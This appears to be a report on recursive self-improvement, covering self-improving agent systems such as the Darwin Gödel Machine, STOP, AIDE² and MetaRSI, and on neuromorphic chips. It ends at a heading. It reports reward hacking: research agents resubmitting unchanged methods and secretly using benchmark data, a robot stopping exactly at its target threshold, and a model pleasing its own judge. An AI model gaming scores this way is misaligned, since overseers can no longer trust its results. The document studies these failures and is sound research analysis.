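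Suppose a developer's software has become twice as efficient. When the old and new improvers start from the same system, the new one raises efficiency 1.6 times as fast. When a given improver is tested on both the old and new systems, it works only half as fast on the new one. The new improver working on the new system therefore progresses at 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times the earlier rate, so the next doubling will take 25% longer than the last. If the new improver had been 2.2 times as fast, the product would be 1.1, and the next doubling would take about 9% less time. Repeating both tests over several doublings, with the same number of chips, would show whether the gains compound.

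Only the leading laboratories could do this with their best models, and each round would use chips that they want for other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest several easier ways to gather evidence. Companies could publish how much computation they spend on training, experiments and research agents. They could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computation, perhaps with AI agents as the labour. The easiest way would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, chips aren't yet the main constraint.

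## What self-improving systems built from existing tools have shown

Researchers outside the leading laboratories have built much smaller self-improving systems around models that anyone can rent, and have published how the systems work and how much they improved. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether developers could make a seed AI by combining existing tools.

### EURISKO

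Programmers tried to build self-improving systems long before language models existed. Douglas Lenat's program AM started from basic set theory and rediscovered prime numbers and other mathematical ideas, using fixed heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. As Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also write, alter and test its own heuristics because it stored them as editable code in the programming language Lisp.

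According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, EURISKO's strategies won national competitions in the space combat game Traveller two years in a row, even though the rules were changed after the first win to stop it. It also did well at designing computer chips.

EURISKO could therefore change part of its own improver, which many later systems can't do. But Ren and colleagues add that it depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its results and removed heuristics that led nowhere. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the success came from the program, because Lenat kept the code private. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong user complained that nobody seemed to have confirmed the results. The code has since turned up, and *EURISKO*, by the GitHub user seveno4, gives instructions for running it, so someone could now try to confirm them.

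### How current systems fit together

In a typical current system, a language model proposes changes and makes them with a code editor. A search procedure decides which version to change next, and an automatic grader scores the results. The grader does much of the work that EURISKO left to its user.

The harness is the code around the model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. Chen, Wang and Qu call changes to the harness the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself, because an agent can read and edit its harness like any other code. Changing the model means training it, which is slower and harder to undo. Language models also make useful changes much easier to find. Ren and colleagues note that older self-modifying programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where hardly any change is useful. A language model can instead propose a change in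 plain English, such as having the agent stop reading whole files, and then write the code for it.

The grader matters because models judge their own work poorly. Chen, Wang and Qu report that without outside feedback, language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment in which a model learned from its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Most builders now use an outside check, such as running the code to see whether it works.

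### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that checks changes to its code with tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of modified agents. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, which analyzes logs of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The system then runs the child on the benchmark. It adds the child to the archive if the child still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, so the system can return later to a version that looked unpromising.

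*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results. After 80 rounds of self-improvement, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents had learned to read only the relevant lines of a file, replace exact pieces of text and try again when a fix was empty. They also wrote several fixes and chose the best. Small details made a large difference. Two agents set out to make more precise edits, but one scored 23.3% on SWE-bench and the other 40.5%.

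Choosing the best of about 80 agents probably inflated the scores. The best agent scored 38% on a 50-task version of Polyglot but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark doesn't seem to be harder, because the first agent scored about 14% on both. Luck may therefore explain part of the 24-point gain on the smaller set, but the best agent still beat the first by 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Some of the improvement also carried over between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, although the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

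Several important parts stayed fixed. The system couldn't change the language model's weights, the rules for keeping agents in the archive or how it chose parent agents, and people picked the benchmarks.

Because each agent modifies its own code, agents that get better at coding might also get better at improving themselves. To test this, the researchers ran a version with a fixed improver. Its best agent reached only 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

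Both results suggest that the later agents were better improvers, but the comparison wasn't a swap test, since the two versions soon had different agents to work on. A coding score is also not a reliable measure of how good an improver is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite research on similar agents in which an agent's own score could differ from how well its descendants did.

### What STOP and AlphaEvolve can change

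STOP, a 2024 system, starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies that program to its own code. It keeps the versions that seem best at improving other programs, but never changes the language model itself.

STOP also compared the original and self-improved versions on the same tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. The improved version did better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's warning that a system needs a fair amount of intelligence before it can usefully improve itself.

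Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a population of programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It can change the program that solves a problem, but little about how it searches for a better one. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) that people still design most of the search procedure in such systems.

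AlphaEvolve can still contribute to a larger loop. Chen, Wang and Qu note that it has discovered algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure for building AI. If one of these makes training cheaper, developers may get a better language model, which could then propose better algorithms. But each cycle requires a new model and a lot of human work.

### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that makes AI research agents, built AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of such an agent. The system has two loops, one inside the other.

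In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program, a score to improve and a fixed dollar budget for each task. It edits the program, checks the score and tries again until the money runs out, then hands in one version. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles from programming contests and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, another agent tries to improve the research agent's code by proposing a rewrite. The rewritten agent works through all the tasks and replaces the current version only if it gets a higher average grade.

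The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees, so the agent can't raise it just by exploiting quirks in the visible scores. This prevented many mistakes, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible scores. Every version also gets the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by using more resources.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

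Weco's three full runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that made 99 useless proposals would accept about four by luck, so the number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence that they helped.

Results on four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites are much more convincing. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
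|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four tests. It clearly beat Weco's production agent on the programming contests, but the differences on the two machine-learning benchmarks are small enough to be chance. The weather result is striking because the task was unlike any of the original ones, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent.

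Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes mattered most. The starting agent always worked on its best attempt so far, whereas the final agent switches between five broad strategies. The starting agent also put its entire history into its prompts, and some of its runs crashed when the history became too long for the model. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more money for new attempts.

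This makes the loop look useful but also shows that it had an easy starting point. Weco had made the starting agent by stripping down an older product. Weco's production agent already used much shorter prompts, so the loop was partly fixing problems that the company's engineers had already dealt with.

The language models didn't change during the run. Gemini 3 Flash ran the research agents, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop. A stronger model may make some harness improvements unnecessary. With Claude Fable 5, the final agent still beat the starting agent on programming contests, but the two were about equal on MLE-Bench.

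### The ignition test

Throughout the eight-day run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting. The research agent got better, but the improver never changed, much like a fixed program that tunes a chess engine every night. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the improved agent was also a better improver by putting it in charge of the outer loop, which they call the ignition test.

The test started with the best agent from the first half of the run, which the outer loop had accepted at step 47. In one arm, this agent rewrote a copy of itself. In the other, Weco's production agent rewrote the same starting copy. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 when the improved agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the production agent did.

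The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, versus about 40 for the production agent. It may need fewer attempts, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs of each agent too few to tell. They conclude only that the improved agent was not obviously worse at the job.

A small difference would take many more runs to detect. If final grades vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, three runs per arm give a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/3), or about 0.008, for the difference, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 0.01. Reducing the standard error to 0.0025 would take 32 runs per arm, or 64 in total. At the speed of the original run, 50 steps take about four days, so the 64 runs would take more than 250 days one after another. Weco could run them at the same time, but it would still have to pay for all of them.

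The original run also ended at almost the same grade, 0.778. That may be close to the best Gemini 3 Flash can do on these tasks with this budget. If so, even a much better improver would have finished near 0.78, and the number of steps it took to get there would be more informative than its final grade.

The improved agent descends from the stripped-down agent, not from Weco's production agent. To learn whether the accepted rewrites had produced a better improver, Weco would therefore need to put the stripped-down agent in charge of the outer loop as well. The improved agent might beat the stripped-down agent but only tie with the production agent. That would show that the rewrites had produced a better improver, but not that AIDE² could outdo Weco's engineers.

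The ignition test therefore neither shows an improver gain nor rules one out. Weco was also testing its own product on tasks it had chosen, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the rest of Weco's account is more credible because the company published an inconclusive result on the most important question.

### How often researchers test the improver

Few other developers have gone even this far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it. They found 114 studies that had built and tested a self-improving loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

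Only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results of each run. The figure was 14% in a random sample that people checked by hand. Without repeat runs, a reader can't tell whether a good result came from a reliable method or from luck. For example, Weco's best run had seven accepted rewrites, which would have looked typical if Weco had published only that run.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four ran a matched swap test. The later improver won in three of them, and STOP, the fourth, had a mixed result.

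MetaRSI provides the clearest evidence among these systems. Its developers made two copies of the same system and had the original improver work on one and an updated improver on the other. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, an improver gain of 2.3 points. The tests covered coding and science questions with definite answers. MASS is less convincing because its gains were in scores given by AI judges, while its results were flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

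Several studies show gains that faded quickly or didn't hold up outside the self-improvement loop. In ECG-RSI, three successive rounds added 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside benchmarks. In a robotics study, every accepted change passed its tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The robot counted as having reached its target once it came within a certain distance, and it had learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every change the system accepted.

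The census misses similar work that uses other words. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification, and people who checked a sample found many errors. Of the 173 papers the search found, 106 had appeared since the start of September, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments.

### Research with and without a score

All of these systems have a number to improve. Two experiments with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, show how much that helps.

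In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem and shared their results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, got a score and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

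A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents had to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero overall. This kept the agents from fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

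The agents' best methods reduced all ten unwanted behaviours. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning agent method had the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say this isn't a direct comparison.

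Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they may not need people to suggest methods for problems like these. The agents still relied on people to choose the problems, build the benchmarks and set the rules. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data.

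In an early trial on a larger model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, they brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. The scores measure how well the model behaves, so they don't show whether it became better at AI research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 a task without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for computation to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

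The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, much like those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

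A better grader alone might not have fixed the agents' papers. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. These reviewers spotted many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Chen, Wang and Qu see the lack of reliable checks as the main limit on self-improvement, yet these agents received useful criticism and didn't use it well.

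The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers to questions they had spent months on. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the results describe mid-2026 rather than a lasting limit.

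### How near any system is to borderline

Whether a borderline seed AI already exists depends on which tasks count. MetaRSI seems to qualify on coding and science questions with definite answers, because it has a measured improver gain and people still choose its tasks and tests. STOP also qualifies on its own tasks when it runs on GPT-4. Nobody has shown that a system qualifies on the ordinary work of AI research.

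| System | What it can change | Evidence of an improver gain |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | No measurement |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given task | None, since people design most of the search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agents' tools and ways of working | Suggestive, but no swap test |
| STOP | The program that makes improvements | Yes with GPT-4, no with two weaker models |
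| MetaRSI | Its improver | 7.2 points added instead of 4.9 |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness | Inconclusive |

AIDE² comes closest to the ordinary work of AI research because its tasks include training models and improving other agents. It could qualify as a borderline seed AI for that work without any new invention if a larger test showed that its rewrites produce better improvers. The work that Kirgis and colleagues tested is much further from being automated, but a borderline system could leave it to people.

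MetaRSI's result also covers only one step. Nobody knows whether its updated improver could produce an even better one, and the gain might fade as it did in ECG-RSI.

To keep getting better, a system would probably have to improve its language model as well as its harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, STOP and AIDE² all leave the model unchanged, which limits how much they can improve but makes each attempt quick. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days. If each had required a week of training, trying them one at a time would have taken almost two years.

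## What neuromorphic chips do and what has been measured on them

A self-improving system can try more changes if each attempt uses less energy. Supporters of neuromorphic hardware hope to save energy with chips modelled on the brain, which runs on less than 20 watts. Researchers have run language models on such chips and measured some savings, but the most impressive figures come from small models, estimates or comparisons with chips that were mostly idle.

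### Why moving data costs energy

An ordinary AI chip keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory and fetches them as needed. On an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from separate memory typically takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a calculation on the chip takes only a few, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Newer chips use less energy per calculation, but the energy needed to move data hasn't fallen as much.

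This is a particular problem for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A standard model uses all its weights for each token. If it has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chip has to fetch 64 bits 2 billion times, which uses 2.6 to 5.2 joules per token at these rates. If the calculation takes 4 picojoules per weight, it adds only about 0.03 joules.

A data centre can save most of the energy needed to fetch the weights by serving many users at once. If 64 users share each fetch, fetching takes 0.04 to 0.08 joules per token. But the chip also has to reread a record of each user's text so far, called the key-value cache, and users can't share that. In a long conversation, the cache can take up more memory than the model.

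A chip that stores its weights next to its computing circuits therefore saves the most when it serves one user, and less in a busy data centre. It also helps less with training, because a conventional chip can use each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens.

### Three kinds of chip

Digital spiking chips have many small cores, each with its own memory. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores, and each can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. When a neuron fires, its core sends a message, called a spike, to the cores that hold the neurons it connects to. The message has to identify its sender because the neurons share wires (Yousefzadeh, 2025, *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*). In one design, storing the routes for these messages takes about a quarter of the total memory.

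SpiNNaker2, a successor to a chip from Europe's Human Brain Project, uses small general-purpose processors with extra circuits for common neural-network operations. Yousefzadeh compares it with two other chips on the same small network. SpiNNaker2 used 7.1 microjoules per answer, compared with 372 for Intel's first Loihi and 34 for SENECA, a research chip he worked on.

IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside computation but doesn't use spikes, and it only runs models that have already been trained. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip, which has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory. That is too little memory for a language model, so the system spreads the model over many cards. A model with 8 billion parameters needs two cards for each of its 40 layers and four for its output, or 84 in total. The weights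 stay on their cards, and each card passes only a short list of numbers to the next.

Analogue chips do the calculation inside the memory itself. They can use memristors, components that keep whatever electrical conductance a voltage pulse gives them. A grid of memristors stores a layer's weights as conductances. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs, and the current in each column gives an output:

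I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + …

Here *I* is the current, each *V* is a voltage and each *G* is a conductance. Suppose one input applies 0.2 volts to a conductance of 10 microsiemens and another applies 0.1 volts to a conductance of 30 microsiemens. The column then carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamps. The grid does all the multiplications and additions at once, without moving any weights.

The rest of the computer is usually digital, so extra circuits have to turn numbers into voltages, then turn the resulting currents back into numbers. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) that this conversion, along with calibration and flaws in the components, can cancel the energy saving. Memristor grids are also poorly suited to parts of a language model such as the key-value cache, which grows with every token. A memristor chip from Peking University achieved a 478-fold speed-up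 in July 2026, but it was modelling the surface of the brain, a very different task from running a language model.

### How a spiking neuron works

The most common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs, loses part of the total at each step and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeMLLM*, write it as follows:

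U[t] = λ × U[t−1] + X[t] − V × S[t−1]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] ≥ V, otherwise 0

*U* is the neuron's potential, *X* is its input, and λ is the share of its potential that the neuron keeps from one step to the next. *V* is the threshold, and *S* is 1 when the neuron fires. The last term of the first equation lowers the potential after a spike. The table shows a neuron whose potential starts at zero, with λ at 0.8 and a threshold of 1.

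| Step | Input | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.22 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.38 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 0.30 | no |

At step 4, the neuron's old potential falls from 1.22 to 0.8 × 1.22 = 0.98. The neuron also loses 1 because it has just fired and gains 0.5 from its input. Once the input stops, the potential leaks away and the neuron sends nothing.

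### When rare spikes save energy

A neuron that receives a spike only has to add the weight of that connection, and a neuron that receives no spike does nothing. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, each connected to the same 1,000 neurons. An ordinary chip performs a million multiplications and a million additions. If 5% of the inputs spike, a spiking chip performs 50,000 additions.

However, a spike carries less information than a number, so a spiking network may need many steps to do what an ordinary network does in one. Its energy use, compared with an ordinary layer, is roughly

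f × T × c

where *f* is the share of inputs that spike at each step and *T* is the number of steps. The cost *c* is the energy it takes to deliver and add one spike, divided by the energy of one ordinary multiplication and addition.

A neuron that represents a number by counting spikes needs 15 steps to cover 16 levels. Suppose *c* is one half. If 5% of the inputs spike at each step, the spiking layer uses 38% as much energy as the ordinary one. The two layers use equal energy at about 13%, and at 20% the spiking layer uses 1.5 times as much.

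According to Yousefzadeh, only 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are usually active at any moment. An ordinary network converted to spikes may be much more active, and delivering more spikes takes more energy. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta expect the most reliable savings in jobs such as always-on sensing, where nothing happens most of the time. Conventional chips can also skip some zeros when the zeros follow a regular pattern, which further narrows the advantage of neuromorphic chips.

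### Size compared with the brain

The largest neuromorphic systems still have far fewer neurons than a human brain. Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024 and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Patel and Singh describe China's Darwin Monkey as having 960 chips and filling a rack.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
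|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | roughly 100 trillion | under 20 watts |

The brain has about 75 times as many neurons as Hala Point but nearly 800 times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. Matching the brain's synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which could draw 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much power as a brain uses. This comparison is rough because estimates of the number of synapses in the brain vary several-fold.

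Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. This speed doesn't make up for the missing synapses, because each connection needs its own place in memory. Intel compares the system's number of neurons to an owl's, but nobody knows how to connect and train them to do what an owl does. If a seed AI needs a new learning algorithm, adding artificial neurons won't provide one.

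Intel also claims that Hala Point can perform 20,000 trillion operations per second, at more than 15 trillion per second for each watt. But Intel measured the efficiency on a network that processed random noise. Nine-tenths of the network's connections had been removed and only 10% of its neurons were active, so about 1 in 100 of the original connections were used at each step. Intel also says the system can process just over 380 trillion synapses per second, so most of the 20,000 trillion operations seem to be ones that the chips skipped. Skipping unnecessary work is an advantage, but the efficiency figure doesn't show how efficiently Hala Point would run a useful model.

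### The tenfold saving on Loihi 2

The popular claim that neuromorphic chips can run language models with a tenth of the energy comes from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a model that suits such chips. Nearly all the model's weights are −1, 0 or 1, so the chip can subtract, skip or add each input instead of multiplying. The model also replaces the Transformer's attention with a memory that stays the same size however long the text gets.

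Zhu and colleagues compared a 370-million-parameter version running on Loihi 2 with two slightly larger Transformers running on a Jetson Orin Nano. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer that draws at most 15 watts and is built for devices rather than data centres. Loihi 2 used 71 millijoules to generate each token, while the Jetson used at least 719.

The Loihi figure is an estimate, though. The researchers ran one of the model's 24 blocks on one chip, calculated the energy for the whole model and allowed for a 20% slowdown from communication between chips. Four of them also worked on *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test with all 24 blocks on 24 chips. The chips used 405 millijoules per token, nearly six times the estimate, so the Jetson uses about twice as much energy as Loihi rather than about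 10 times as much.

The 24 chips used about 17 watts instead of the 4 implied by the single-chip estimate, and generated 41.5 tokens per second instead of 59.4. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the energy use close to that estimate. But the test left out the layers that translate between words and the model's internal numbers, and the output layer alone would need seven more chips.

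The table gives the energy per token in millijoules. The ranges cover different text lengths, and the chips served one user at a time.

| Chip and model | Writing a token | Reading a token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, estimated from one chip | 71 | 3.4 |
| Loihi 2, measured on 24 chips | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Transformers with 400–500 million parameters | 719 to about 1,200 | 4.4 to 17.9 |
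| H100, Transformer with 370 million parameters | 5,500 to 8,200 | 3.8 to 11.3 |
| H100, same model as on Loihi 2 | 9,800 to 10,100 | 0.9 to 6.1 |

Most of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, sits idle when it runs such a small model for one user, which makes it look very inefficient at generating text. If the chip could serve more users without slowing down or drawing more power, the Transformer running on it would match Loihi 2's energy use per token at about 14 users. In practice, the chip would draw more power, so it would need more than 14 users, but data centres routinely share a chip among many users.

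An H100 has more to do when reading a prompt, since it can process all the tokens at once. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it used 0.9 millijoules per token to run the same model, about a quarter as much as Loihi 2. This suggests that Loihi 2's advantage may disappear in a busy data centre.

The comparison with the Jetson also used different models. The model on Loihi 2 averaged about 40% on six language tests, whereas Qwen, one of the models on the Jetson, averaged 51%. Abreu and colleagues think better training could close much of the gap. They couldn't run their own model on the Jetson, which didn't support the necessary software, so they couldn't separate the chip's effect from the model's.

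Intel reported much larger savings when it announced Hala Point, saying it used up to 100 times less energy than conventional chips. Those savings were for optimisation problems and small tasks such as processing sound and video. For language models, a twofold saving is a better guide so far, and even that comes from a very small model.

### Speed and energy on NorthPole

NorthPole has run much larger models than Loihi 2. DeBole and colleagues tested IBM's Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, on 84 cards. The system served 28 users at once, and each user got a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 tokens per second. To make the model fit, the researchers stored its weights with 4 bits each. After further training to recover the lost accuracy, it matched the original model across 19 tests.

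The 84 cards and their six servers used 10 kilowatts and generated about 10,300 tokens per second, or roughly 1 joule per token. IBM extrapolated its often-quoted figure of 30 kilowatts for a full rack from this test. The paper includes no measurements of a conventional chip running the same model, so we can't tell from it how much energy NorthPole saves, if any. Patel and Singh cite an earlier result in which NorthPole was up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100, but the task was image recognition.

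Servers use much of the power. The six servers would draw 3.7 kilowatts in total even when idle. In an earlier IBM test, 16 cards ran a model with 3 billion parameters on 672 watts, not counting the server, which draws another 615 watts when idle. Comparing only the chips can therefore make a neuromorphic system look far more efficient than it is.

NorthPole's speed is more impressive than its energy figures. Agents often work through long tasks one token at a time, so a fast response to each user matters more for them than the total number of tokens produced for all users. Cards usually need large batches of requests to stay busy, which slows responses for every user, but NorthPole works well with very small batches.

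The design that makes the system this fast also leaves it short of memory. It can serve 28 users when each has about 2,000 tokens of text, but only 14 when each has about 4,000. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks. IBM makes NorthPole with an older 12-nanometre process, so a version made with a newer process could probably fit more memory on each chip.

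### Spiking versions of large models

NorthPole doesn't use spikes, which are simple on-off pulses, and the model on Loihi 2 sends 16-bit numbers between its neurons instead. Models that use only spikes have been much smaller. SpikeGPT, which Patel and Singh describe as the first fully spiking model that generates text, had at most 216 million parameters. Its developers reported about five times lower energy use on neuromorphic hardware.

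In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted much larger models that had already been trained into spiking models. These were Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They rounded each neuron's potential to a small whole number, then turned that number into a series of spikes. To keep spikes rare, they allowed negative as well as positive spikes, which halves the number of steps, and used a cut-off that turns more of the small values into zero.

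In their examples, the share of neurons that spike falls from 50% to 20% or 10%. By the formula above, halving the steps and reducing the share from 50% to 10% would cut energy use to a tenth. Xu, Qiu and colleagues claim their method uses up to 13 times less energy than an ordinary version of the model that uses 4-bit numbers. They present the method as a guide for future neuromorphic chips, so we don't yet know how much of that saving a real chip would deliver.

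Xu, Qin and colleagues converted models that handle both images and text into spiking networks, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They give each time step a different value instead of counting spikes. With three steps worth 1, 2 and 4, a neuron can represent 5 by firing at the first and third steps. This is binary notation, sent one digit at a time. Counting would take five spikes to represent 5, and up to 15 steps to cover the same range of positive and negative numbers.

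Using fewer steps can make a model perform much worse. On a test of reading text in images, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.1 in its original form. With the older counting method, it scored 82.6 using 15 steps but only 3.5 using seven. With the new method, it scored 83.5 using three steps for images and four for text, and 78.3 using two for images and three for text.

The researchers also designed a dedicated accelerator for these spiking models, which they report was 25.8 times as power-efficient as a GPU running the original model in 16-bit numbers. Some of that gain probably comes from using fewer bits per number, which conventional chips can also do, and some comes from building a circuit for a single purpose. The 13-fold claim is a fairer comparison because it compares the spiking model with a 4-bit one.

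These converted models are large enough for useful work, but they get their abilities from conventional training. They show that a spiking network can retain most of what an ordinary model has learned, but it doesn't follow that one could learn as much by itself.

### Training, software and fair comparisons

A seed AI that improves its own language model would need to train that model, and no neuromorphic chip has trained a language model close to the size of the leading ones. NorthPole isn't built for training. Even to adapt the 8-billion-parameter model to it, DeBole and colleagues needed eight H100s for up to two weeks.

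Spikes make training harder. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the result. But a small change in a neuron's potential usually doesn't affect whether it fires, so the calculation usually gives no indication of how to adjust the weights. Developers get around this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training, a technique called surrogate gradients. The network also has to run for many steps, and Yousefzadeh describes training a spiking network on GPUs as extremely slow.

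Some neuromorphic chips, including Loihi 2, can adjust their own connections as they run. Intel hopes this will let language models learn continuously from new data without periodic retraining. That would be more useful to a seed AI than a modest energy saving, but in 2024 Intel described it as a goal for future research and gave no results for language models.

The software is also immature. To run their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for the neurons and replace standard mathematical functions with whole-number approximations. Adding up a value across a layer took extra neurons, because each neuron can access only its own state. On a GPU, standard libraries handle all of this. An AI that can write such code might make the chips easier to use, but someone would still have to build and test the tools.

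The comparisons are also out of date, because Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and data centres now have newer chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A convincing test would run equally capable models for a realistic number of users and count the energy of the whole system, including the servers, but none of these experiments does all of that.

In August 2026, Patel and Singh concluded that no neuromorphic chip could run a language model of the size that leading companies use. They expect the chips to be most useful for small models on low-power devices. For data centres, they think combining GPUs with memory chips that can do some calculations is more promising. In one such design, AttAcc, the memory handles only attention, and the system runs a model with 175 billion parameters up to 2.7 times as energy-efficiently as a conventional system with the same amount of memory. Data centres could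 therefore get some of the benefit of keeping memory close to computation without using spikes or giving up their existing software.

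## How far neuromorphic hardware could move the date

Neuromorphic chips could bring a seed AI closer by making it cheaper to run AI systems that do research or to train new models. They might also let an AI learn as it works or use learning algorithms copied from the brain. Cheaper computation would probably move the date by only a year or two, because conventional computing is already growing fast. Continuous learning and brain-like algorithms could matter more, but both depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

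### What the chips would have to do

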